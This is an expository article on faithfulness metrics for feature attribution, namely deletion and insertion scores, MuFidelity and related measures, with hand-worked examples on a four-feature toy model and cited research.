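# Faithfulness metrics for feature attribution: deletion, insertion and MuFidelity, and how subset size affects their reliability

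## What it means to test an attribution by masking features

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a table, and returns an output. An attribution is a vector with one number per feature, which represents how much that feature contributed to the output. The output being explained is called the score. It is usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit (the unbounded number that the model computes before converting it to a probability).

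Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which produce such vectors. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from gradients inside an image network. RISE averages the score over many randomly masked copies of the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory discussed below. Their results often differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Faithfulness metrics are meant to show which of two conflicting attributions describes the model better.

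Roughly one fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an image classifier that correctly labelled one of these photographs "horse". The attribution, drawn as a heatmap over the picture, put the most weight on the watermark. The researchers then deleted the watermark, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the same watermark into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked the flaw for many years.

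Loan decisions are an example with tabular data. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that turns down an applicant to send a notice with the principal reasons, and its official interpretation requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an invented applicant to a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. The applicant has four adverse entries. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3, and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. One attribution method that a bank's researchers have proposed for such notices would give these entries scores of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, in that order, so a notice with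 room for two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries.

### Why there is no answer key

For real models and real data, nobody has a correct attribution to compare against. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, call the correct attribution fundamentally ill-defined on real datasets, because it depends on what the particular network has learned, which nobody knows in advance. For example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* also covers a deep neural network on the same horse class, and that network's heatmaps centred on the middle of the picture, where the animal usually is. A heatmap centred on the watermark would be wrong for this network, even though it is right for the model that relies on the watermark in the same photographs.

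In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the label in the world, such as the horse in a picture labelled "horse", or the features that influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones. An attribution is meant to explain the model's prediction, so it should be judged only against the second set.

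So people cannot supply the missing answers by marking what they themselves would look at. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists the usual methods, which are to measure how closely the highlighted words match those that human annotators marked, or to ask people directly. Neither method measures faithfulness. Someone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human labels also reflect what people think the model should do, so they are useless for explaining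 its mistakes.

A faithful explanation can seem implausible, and the reverse also happens. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier trained on X-rays in which every positive image happens to have a small cross at the bottom. A heatmap centred on the cross would strike a doctor as a bad explanation, even though it accurately showed what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite failure, in a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the answers with odd-looking highlights and would make better decisions, so the system would do well in a user study even though its highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. In a courtroom, where a judge might rely on the stated grounds of a risk prediction, Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible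 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue for asking how faithful an attribution is, and for which models and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose the difference.

Some researchers work around the lack of known correct attributions by building artificial data. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted coloured circles, squares and triangles onto busy illustrated backgrounds and trained networks to name the shape. They drew the backgrounds for every class from the same pool, so the backgrounds carried no information about the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so it is reasonable to assume that they relied on the pixels of the shape. Such data is valuable for checking metrics, but it only establishes which region matters, not how to divide the credit within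 it. It also does not help with a network trained on hospital scans.

### The experiment behind the metrics

Since nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on differing assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. The proxies that concern us here all run the same basic experiment on an input x with score s(x):

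1. Choose a set S of features.
2. Replace each feature in S by a fill value, such as grey for a pixel or the column average for a table entry, and leave the rest of the input alone. This is masking.
3. Run the model again and read off the new score s(x∖S) for the same class as before, even if the model now prefers another class.
4. Compare the drop, Δ(S) = s(x) − s(x∖S), with what the attribution implied about S.

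Deleting the watermark was one example of this experiment. Masking is a substitute for removing features, because most models cannot run with missing inputs. For instance, a network built for a fixed grid of pixels needs a number in every position.

An attribution implies different things about S depending on how one reads it, and Shanklin and colleagues stress that the vector itself does not determine the reading. If its numbers are contributions in the units of the score, masking S should lower the score by about the sum of the attributions in S. If only their order matters, masking the highest-ranked features should lower the score more than masking the lowest-ranked ones. One can also use the vector only to select a few important features, then ask whether the prediction depends on them.

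Adding up attributions also assumes that features contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They report that the literature relies on it, but they do not endorse it themselves. The assumption fails for the bank's applicant, because two of the four entries matter only in combination.

The four steps leave several choices to the experimenter, including the unit, which is the smallest part of the input masked at once. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and masking one of them seldom changes the score, so experimenters often mask grid cells or image segments instead. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the usual unit is a stretch of time for time series and a single column or group of columns for tables.

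There are even more options for the fill value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) catalogue the ways existing methods remove a feature. Some set it to zero or to a default such as grey, some blur it, some replace it with a value drawn from other rows of the dataset, and some use a generative model to fill in something that fits the surroundings. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that this choice significantly affects a metric's result.

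The result also depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability. In a two-class model, a logit of 9 corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 and a logit of 4 to 0.982. A mask that cuts the logit from 9 to 4 therefore lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, and an experimenter who records probabilities could mistake an important feature for a minor one.

The experimenter must also decide whether to mask single features, the top of the ranking, or random subsets. Another option is to mask everything except the chosen set, to see whether that set can support the prediction by itself. Finally, the experimenter must combine many runs into one number. Deletion and insertion use the area under a curve of scores, while MuFidelity uses the correlation between score drops and attribution sums. Shanklin and colleagues wrote eight published criteria in a common form, and they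 differ in just these respects: which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response by the model, and how to aggregate.

Many methods also use masking to compute attributions. Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and RISE, work by removing features and summarising the effect on the model's output. They have to summarise because a model with d features has 2^d possible sets of present features, each with its own score, while an attribution contains only d numbers.

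### A model with four features

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the difficulty concrete. It has four features, each either present or masked, and its score is the sum of three parts:

- 5 if feature 1 is present
- 3 if feature 2 or feature 3 is present (having both adds nothing further)
- 1 if feature 4 is present

The score is 9 with all four features present and 0 with all of them masked. Features 2 and 3 are redundant with each other. A masked feature counts as absent, so there is no need to choose a fill value. Here are three attributions for the prediction with all four features present.

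| Attribution | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Shapley values | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 9 |
| B: drop when one feature alone is masked | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C: credit for only one of the redundant pair | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Attribution A consists of the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Start with every feature masked, restore them one by one in some order, and note how much the score rises at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In a formula, with u(S) for the score when only the features in S are present,

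φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S that lack feature i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Feature 2 brings a rise of 3 if it arrives before feature 3 and a rise of 0 if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, hence 1.5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the empty one, here 9, and two features with identical effects always receive equal values.

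Attribution B records how much the score drops when one feature alone is masked. Masking feature 2 doesn't change the score while feature 3 is present, and vice versa, so both get 0 and a third of the score goes unexplained. Covert and colleagues note this as a general weakness of removing features one at a time, since a group of correlated features can get almost no attribution even when the group matters a great deal. For the bank's applicant, single removal makes the total too high instead. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove their whole joint effect of 4, so single removal gives (4, 4, 3, 2.5), which adds up to 13.5 even though the entries raise the log-odds by only 9.5 in total.

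Attribution C gives feature 2 all the credit for the pair and feature 3 none. Restoring the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 produces C. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 would produce (5, 0, 3, 1) instead, and the average of the two attributions is A. According to Covert and colleagues, explanation methods that look for a small set of sufficient features are liable to behave like C, picking one member of a correlated group and dropping the rest.

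Knowing the model's complete rule does not settle which of the three attributions is most faithful. No attribution vector can match every masking result, because masking feature 2 or feature 3 alone leaves the score unchanged, masking both lowers it by 3, and two zeros cannot add up to 3. Artificial data with built-in answers do not settle the question either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's true importance as the drop in the score when that component alone is removed, which makes B correct by definition on this model. Someone who cares about the total would object that B leaves out 3 of the 9 points. C accounts for the total but gives very different scores to two interchangeable features. A gives them equal scores but predicts a drop of 1.5 for masking feature 2, when the actual drop is 0. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which attribution is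 correct usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which properties one wants an attribution to have.

The three vectors differ even in the order of the features. Feature 1 ranks first in all of them, but features 2 and 3 rank jointly above feature 4 in A, both rank below it in B, and feature 4 ranks between them in C.

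## Deletion and insertion scores: testing the ranking of features

Deletion and insertion scores use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. For deletion, an experimenter masks features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's score after each step. If the top-ranked features matter most, the model's score falls early. For insertion, the experimenter starts with every feature masked and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the model's score rise early.

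### Perturbation curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps without relying on human judgement. They treated a heatmap as an ordered list of locations in an image and destroyed the information at those locations in turn, a procedure they called most relevant first (MoRF). If s₀ is the score of the intact image and sₖ the score after k removals, their summary is the area over the perturbation curve:

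AOPC = (1/(L+1)) Σ (s₀ − sₖ), summed over k = 0, 1, …, L,

and averaged over the images in a dataset. It is the mean drop in score along the curve, so larger values are better.

In their experiments, they replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise, and repeated this ten times with new noise. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. They compared three heatmap methods with a random ordering of the blocks on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, had the largest area on all three collections. Heatmaps built from plain gradients did worse than the random ordering on one collection, which comparing the heatmap methods only with each other would not have shown.

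Samek and colleagues also removed features in the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF). In this order, a good heatmap keeps the score high until late in the sequence. They proposed the area between the two curves as another measure, because a good ranking should make the LeRF curve fall late and the other curve fall early.

### The scores from the RISE paper

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion and insertion scores in the form that most researchers now use. The deletion score works like this:

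1. Rank the units by attribution, highest first, and record the score s₀ of the intact input.
2. Replace the next N units in the ranking by the fill value.
3. Run the model and record the new score for the same class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every unit is masked, which gives scores s₀ to sₙ.
5. Plot each sᵢ against i/n and compute the area under the curve.

With the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines, the area is

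(1/n) Σ (sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ)/2, summed over i = 1, …, n.

The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and puts back N original pixels at a time until the original is complete. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are better. The model stays fixed, unlike in variants that retrain it after removing features.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, interpret a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier completely fails to recognize the bird. That interpretation fits a curve that stays near 1 and then drops abruptly to near 0, but a curve that declines gradually can have the same area under it. They also show that adding up the scores along the curve ranks attributions exactly as the trapezoid rule does, because the two calculations differ only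 in how they weight the endpoints, which are the same for every ranking.

A smaller step size N gives a more detailed curve but requires more runs of the model. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, used 224 steps of 224 pixels each on 224 by 224 pixel images, which takes 225 runs per curve instead of the 50,177 needed for single-pixel steps. The order of pixels within each step does not affect the result. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, instead mask one cell of the heatmap at a time, since many methods produce heatmaps much coarser than the image.

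Researchers also stop the test at different points. Petsiuk and colleagues continue until the whole image is blank or restored. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues follow Samek and colleagues in masking at most 15% of the pixels, because images look less like the model's training data as more pixels are masked.

For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred canvas. If an oval patch is restored onto a plain canvas, the classifier may label the result a balloon because of the patch's shape. Blurring hides fine detail without creating such sharp edges, and it raised the scores of every method. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings and from the coarse pattern that survives.

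On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they tested RISE, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on masked copies), Grad-CAM and a method that slides a blank square across the image. For the network ResNet50, the deletion scores were 0.108, 0.122, 0.123 and 0.142, in that order, and the insertion scores were 0.727, 0.694, 0.677 and 0.662. Both scores ranked the methods in the same order, and did so again for a second network.

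### Insertion is deletion in reverse

If both tests use the same fill value, restoring the top k features produces the same input as masking the other d − k. An insertion curve is then a least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, and the two curves have the same area. Insertion and deletion therefore differ only in the order of removal and the fill value. The RISE procedure changes both, so either could explain a disagreement between its two scores.

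A popular way to combine the two scores is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, as Englebert and colleagues do, so that higher is better. If both scores use the same fill value, the result is the area between the curves that Samek and colleagues proposed in 2015, apart from small differences in normalisation. Hama and colleagues prove that this area averages zero over all random orderings, regardless of how the features interact, so zero is a natural baseline for the combined score.

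Papers do not always use "deletion" for the same removal order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines a deletion curve that keeps the top d − i features after i removals, so the least important features are removed first. The curve records one minus the score. The paper's result that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area is therefore the reversal identity in another notation. This equality does not hold for the deletion score in the RISE paper.

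### Why one attribution can be both best and worst

The four-feature model from the previous section shows how far the two scores can diverge even with the same treatment of masked features. Feature 1 is worth 5 there, the redundant pair 3 and feature 4 just 1. Removing one feature at a time gives these curves:

| Attribution | Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion score | Scores during insertion | Insertion score |
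|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 4, 4, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 5, 8, 8, 9 | 0.708 |
| B | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 9, 4, 3, 3, 0 | 0.403 | 0, 5, 6, 9, 9 | 0.681 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 9, 4, 4, 3, 0 | 0.431 | 0, 5, 8, 9, 9 | 0.736 |

A and B give features 2 and 3 equal values, but the two features are interchangeable, so their order does not matter. For A's deletion score, the trapezoid rule gives (9/2 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 0/2)/4 = 3.375. Dividing by the full score of 9 converts this to 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. A random order would average 0.569 on both tests, so all three attributions do better than chance.

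C has the worst deletion score and the best insertion score. During insertion, feature 3 adds nothing once feature 2 is present, so it is best ranked last, as it is in C. A restores it third, which wastes a step. During deletion, masking feature 2 does not lower the score until feature 3 is masked too. A masks them consecutively and the score falls to 1, whereas C masks feature 4 in between, which leaves the score at 3.

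Hama and colleagues have a general formula for this effect. For a curve that starts at a score of zero, the sum of the scores along it is

Σ (d − last(u) + 1) Δᵤ,

where the sum runs over all groups u of one or more features. Δᵤ is what the group contributes beyond the contributions of the smaller groups inside it, and last(u) is the position in the ranking of its lowest-ranked member. In the insertion test, features 2 and 3 contribute 3 each, and the pair contributes −3, because together they are worth 3 instead of 6. The sum for A is 4·5 + 3·3 + 2·3 + 1·1 − 2·3 = 30, and for C it is 4·5 + 3·3 + 2·1 + 1·3 − 1·3 = 31. The negative term counts twice for A but only once for C, which postpones it to the last step. In general, a good insertion order delays one member of a redundant group for as long as possible.

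The formula also shows that ranking features by their Shapley values does not always give the best insertion score. Hama and colleagues construct a three-feature example, and the case where C scores better than A is another. If features contribute independently, ranking them by Shapley value is best for both tests.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that two criteria that use a single cut-off in the ranking can conflict in the same way, putting the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. In the example here, C is better at finding features that suffice for the prediction, since keeping only its top three preserves the full score of 9, while keeping only A's gives 8. A is better at finding features necessary for the prediction, since removing its top three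 leaves a score of 1, while removing C's leaves 3.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives 0.333 for A, 0.306 for C and 0.278 for B. A ranks first only because the subtraction gives both tests equal weight, and the single number does not show that C scored best on one test and worst on the other.

### What the scores leave out

The attribution vectors (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1) and (1000, 3, 3, 2) have identical deletion and insertion scores because they rank the features in the same order. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this on a bird photograph by sharpening one heatmap to different degrees. The four maps ranged from diffuse to tightly focused, but all had the same scores. The order is enough for people who only want to find the most important features, but someone who concludes from a heatmap that one feature contributed five times as much as another is relying on information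 that neither score tests.

Gomez and colleagues proposed additional measures that correlate each region's attribution with the change in score at the step that masks or restores it. For ResNet50 on bird photographs, the correlations across six methods ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 during deletion. During insertion they ranged from −0.12 to −0.04, so the size of a region's attribution was almost unrelated to the effect of restoring it.

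In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), Walker, Simon and colleagues proposed a score that accounts for both order and magnitude. At each insertion step, they compare the model's score, rescaled to 0–1, with the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features restored so far. They subtract the average gap from the insertion score. For deletion, they compare the model's rescaled score with the share of attribution that remains, and add the average gap to the deletion score. In their example, a noisy heatmap of a warplane had a higher ordinary insertion score than a cleaner one, 0.992 against 0.975. Subtracting their gaps of 0.183 and 0.067 gave adjusted scores of 0.809 and 0.908, which put the cleaner map ahead. The researchers consider this correct because the cleaner map is sharper, but a sharper map may only look more plausible to people, without being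 more faithful to the model.

Taking magnitudes into account does not settle whether A or C is better either, since C still wins on insertion and A on deletion, by wider margins than before. Restoring the features in C's order raises the score by 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are exactly C's values. The gap is therefore zero and C keeps its insertion score of 0.736, while A's falls to 0.667. On deletion, A's score rises from 0.375 to 0.417 and C's from 0.431 to 0.597.

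The scores also depend little on the lower part of the ranking. Once the model's score is close to zero during deletion, or close to its full value during insertion, the order of the remaining features hardly changes the area. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the most important segments of an image dominate the result even when the experimenter removes every segment. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that 80% of the area under deletion curves came from a fairly small number of steps, in which the images were still close to ordinary ones. To test the bottom of the ranking, an experimenter can remove the least relevant features first, but has to stop early, because by the reversal identity a complete run would only reproduce the insertion score.

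Finally, the results depend on whether the experimenter records probabilities, as Petsiuk and colleagues did, or logits, as Gevaert and colleagues did. Suppose the four-feature score is the logit of a two-class model. Masking feature 1 then removes more than half of the logit but barely lowers the probability, as in the previous section's example. Masking feature 4 at the end of A's deletion run lowers the logit by only 1, but the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.5. On the probability scale, the insertion scores of A, B and C all lie between 0.935 and 0.936, because restoring feature 1 alone brings the probability to 0.993. The deletion scores still differ clearly, at 0.861, 0.909 and 0.917.

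Hama and colleagues show that the choice of scale does not change which order of features is best if the logit is a sum of independent contributions, as in logistic regression. The scale can still change how large the differences between methods appear. The logit of one class does not show whether another class has a higher one, so Gevaert and colleagues also count how many features they must remove before the predicted class changes.

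### When one ranking is best at every cut-off

The area combines scores from many cut-offs, so the top n features in the ranking with the best area are not necessarily the best set of n features. Møller and colleagues identify a monotonicity condition under which they are. Let Tₙ be the set of n features that gives the highest score when the model receives only those features. The condition is that each best set contains the one before it, so T₁ lies inside T₂, T₂ inside T₃, and so on. Ranking features in the order they join these sets then gives an insertion curve that no other ranking can exceed at any point, so it also has the largest area.

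The four-feature model meets the condition. The best single feature is feature 1, with a score of 5. The best pair is 1 and 2, with 8, and the best three are 1, 2 and 4, with 9. Feature 3 could replace feature 2 in both sets. C ranks the features in this order, and its insertion curve is at least as high as the others at every step.

In most-relevant-first deletion, the best sets are those whose removal lowers the score the most, and here the condition fails. The best single feature to remove is 1, and the best pair is 1 and 4, which leaves a score of 3. But the best three to remove are 1, 2 and 3, which leaves a score of 1, and that set does not contain feature 4. No ranking is therefore best at both cut-offs, and which ranking has the largest area over the perturbation curve depends on where the experimenter stops. After two removals, B has the largest area, at 3.67 compared with 3.33 for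 A and C. After all four, A has the largest, at 5.4 compared with 5.2 for B and 5.0 for C.

Features that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. For the bank's applicant in the previous section, the short credit history and heavy credit use affect the prediction only together, so the best two entries to keep are the delinquency and the inquiries, which add 5.5 to the log-odds of default. The best three are the delinquency, the short history and the heavy use, which add 7. This set no longer includes the inquiries, so the condition fails for insertion. It holds for deletion, because removing either member of the pair removes their whole joint effect.

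Møller and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but argue that anyone who presents a single heatmap already assumes it, since otherwise each number of features would need its own map. This is a fair objection to reading a heatmap as a set of nested "top n" lists. It is weaker against Shapley values, which are averages over many combinations of features and need not identify the best set of any size.

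They also bound the error from evaluating only some points of the curve, which they do because they use the area to train a network that produces attributions. Suppose that the experimenter picks m of the d cut-offs at random, without repeats, and averages the scores there. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the probability that this estimate misses the true average by more than t is at most

2 exp(−2mt² / (1 − (m − 1)/d)).

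The denominator accounts for the number of unknown points shrinking as more are evaluated. With 224 random cut-offs on an image of 50,176 pixels, the chance of an error above 0.1 is at most 2.2%. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 13,500 cut-offs. For comparison, the deletion scores of RISE and LIME on ResNet50 differed by only 0.014, but those scores are averages over many images, in which random errors largely cancel.

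The bound holds for curves of any shape, so it is pessimistic for well-behaved ones. If the score never rises during deletion, the evenly spaced steps of the usual procedure are far more accurate. The trapezoid rule is then off by at most half the step width times the total fall in score, which is about 0.002 for 224 steps. This guarantee no longer applies if the curve rises in places, which can happen when a mask covers evidence for a competing class.

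## MuFidelity: correlating attributions with output changes over random subsets

MuFidelity uses the sizes of the attributions, whereas the deletion and insertion scores use only their order. An experimenter masks many random subsets of an input's features, each with the same number of features, and checks whether the model's score drops further for the subsets with a larger total attribution.

### Definition and procedure

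Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, introduced the metric under the name "faithfulness", with the symbol μ_F. For an attribution φ of an input x and a subset size k, it is

μ_F = corr( Σ φᵢ , Δ(S) ),

where the sum runs over the features i in S, and the correlation runs over all subsets S of exactly k features. As before, Δ(S) = s(x) − s(x∖S) is the drop in score that results from masking S. Each subset therefore supplies a pair of numbers, the total attribution and the actual drop, and μ_F measures how closely the two vary together.

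In practice, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a subset size k and a fill value.
2. Draw N random subsets of k units each.
3. Add up the attributions in each subset.
4. Mask each subset in turn, run the model and record the drop in score.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the N sums and the N drops.
6. Do the same for other inputs and average the correlations.

If aⱼ is the attribution sum for the j-th subset, Δⱼ is its drop, and ā and Δ̄ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is

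r = Σ (aⱼ − ā)(Δⱼ − Δ̄) / √[ Σ (aⱼ − ā)² · Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)² ].

It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

Most inputs have too many subsets to test them all. An image divided into 81 cells has about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ subsets of 16 cells, and experimenters typically draw a few hundred at most. Bhatt and colleagues caution that with sampled subsets "we may not get an accurate estimate of the criterion". The size of the error depends on k as well as N.

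The procedure takes N + 1 runs of the model per input. The subsets don't depend on the attribution, so an experimenter can reuse the recorded drops for every method being compared, whereas deletion requires new runs for each ranking.

Bhatt and colleagues' experiments depart somewhat from their definition. They masked one random subset in each of at least 50 inputs, then correlated the resulting logits with the average attribution in each subset. For a single input, using the average instead of the sum would not change the correlation, because the average is the sum divided by k, and using the masked logit instead of the drop would only reverse its sign. Across different inputs, however, the unmasked logits also vary, which can affect the correlation regardless of the masking. On Iris, a dataset with four measurements per flower, setting two measurements to zero gave correlations of 0.67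 for SHAP, 0.60 for Integrated Gradients and 0.14 for plain gradients.

### The calculation for six pairs

The four-feature model has only six subsets of size 2, so μ_F at k = 2 requires no sampling. Here are the sums and drops for attribution A, the Shapley values (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1).

| Masked features | Sum of attributions | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 6.5 | 5 |
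| 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

The sums average 4.5 and the drops average 3.5. Subtracting these averages leaves deviations of 2, 2, 1.5, −1.5, −2 and −2 for the sums, and 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −2.5 for the drops. The products of the paired deviations add up to 20.5. The squared deviations add up to 20.5 for the sums and 23.5 for the drops, so

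r = 20.5 / √(20.5 × 23.5) = 0.934.

The sums equal the drops for two of the pairs. The other four pairs each contain only one of the redundant features 2 and 3, so A overestimates their drops by 1.5.

### Three related metrics

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) groups MuFidelity with several other metrics in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. All compare attributions with the effects of changing the input, but they differ in which changes they make and how they measure the mismatch.

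The simplest version changes one feature at a time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features, recorded the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the attributions. They used this to compare LIME and SHAP with a network they had designed to produce its own explanations. This calculation is MuFidelity with k = 1. An input with d features has only d such subsets, so an experimenter can test them all. Attribution B would score 1 on this test, because its values are exactly these drops.

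Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a stricter property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every subset of n features, the sum of the attributions equals the drop in score:

Σ φᵢ = Δ(S) for all S with |S| = n.

Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied satisfies this property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. To compare the methods, they measured how nearly each one satisfied it, using the Pearson correlation over 100 random subsets of each input and averaging over about a thousand inputs. This is the same calculation as MuFidelity. They repeated it for many subset sizes and always used zero as the fill value, while Bhatt and colleagues' definition takes a single subset size and leaves the fill value open.

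A correlation of 1 is easier to achieve than Sensitivity-n, because the drops only have to follow some rising straight line, Δ(S) = α Σ φᵢ + β. If they do, multiplying each attribution by α and adding β/k gives a new attribution that satisfies Sensitivity-k exactly. For the four-feature model, no attribution does this at k = 2. To match the drops for the pairs among features 1, 2 and 3, their attributions would have to be 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Feature 4 would then need 2.5 to account for the drop of 6 when it is masked with feature 1. But the attributions of features 2 and 4 would then add up to 4, and masking those two features lowers the score by only 1. No attribution can therefore score 1 on MuFidelity for this model at k = 2.

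Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Their metric, infidelity, is

E[ ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) )² ],

where I is a random vector of changes to the input and E is the average over such changes. Lower is better. Masking random subsets is one way to choose I, but the definition also allows random noise or several fill values. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, since scattered missing pixels lose little information when their neighbours remain.

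"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" uses squared error partly because it is easier to optimise, and derives a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity under a given choice of input changes. That attribution is the drop in output from masking each feature alone when the changes mask single features, and the Shapley values when they mask subsets weighted as in SHAP.

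Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, so it treats attributions as rates of change. MuFidelity adds up the attributions themselves, which makes sense only if they are contributions to the score. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's future capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The rates are 1.05 and 10, but the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000. At k = 1, MuFidelity would be 1 for the contributions and −1 for the rates, even though both describe the model correctly. An experimenter should therefore convert rates, such as plain gradients, into contributions before using MuFidelity.

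Shanklin and colleagues describe the choice between squared error and correlation as a choice of how to aggregate over subsets. Infidelity computes a squared error for each subset and averages these errors. Correlation measures each subset only relative to the others, so an attribution can mispredict every drop in the model's output and still score 1.

### Which changes affect the correlation

The following table compares A with several altered vectors on the four-feature model. Infidelity is the average squared error over the same six pairs. The first five vectors rank the features identically, so they have the same deletion score and the same insertion score.

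| Attribution | MuFidelity, k = 2 | Infidelity, k = 2 | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1) | 0.934 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.708 |
| A doubled: (10, 3, 3, 2) | 0.934 | 34.2 | 0.375 | 0.708 |
| A minus 5: (0, −3.5, −3.5, −4) | 0.934 | 81.5 | 0.375 | 0.708 |
| (5, 4, 4, 1) | 0.632 | 14.8 | 0.375 | 0.708 |
| (1000, 3, 3, 2) | 0.926 | about 497,000 | 0.375 | 0.708 |
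| (1, 1, 1, 1) | undefined | 6.2 | depends on tie-breaking | depends on tie-breaking |

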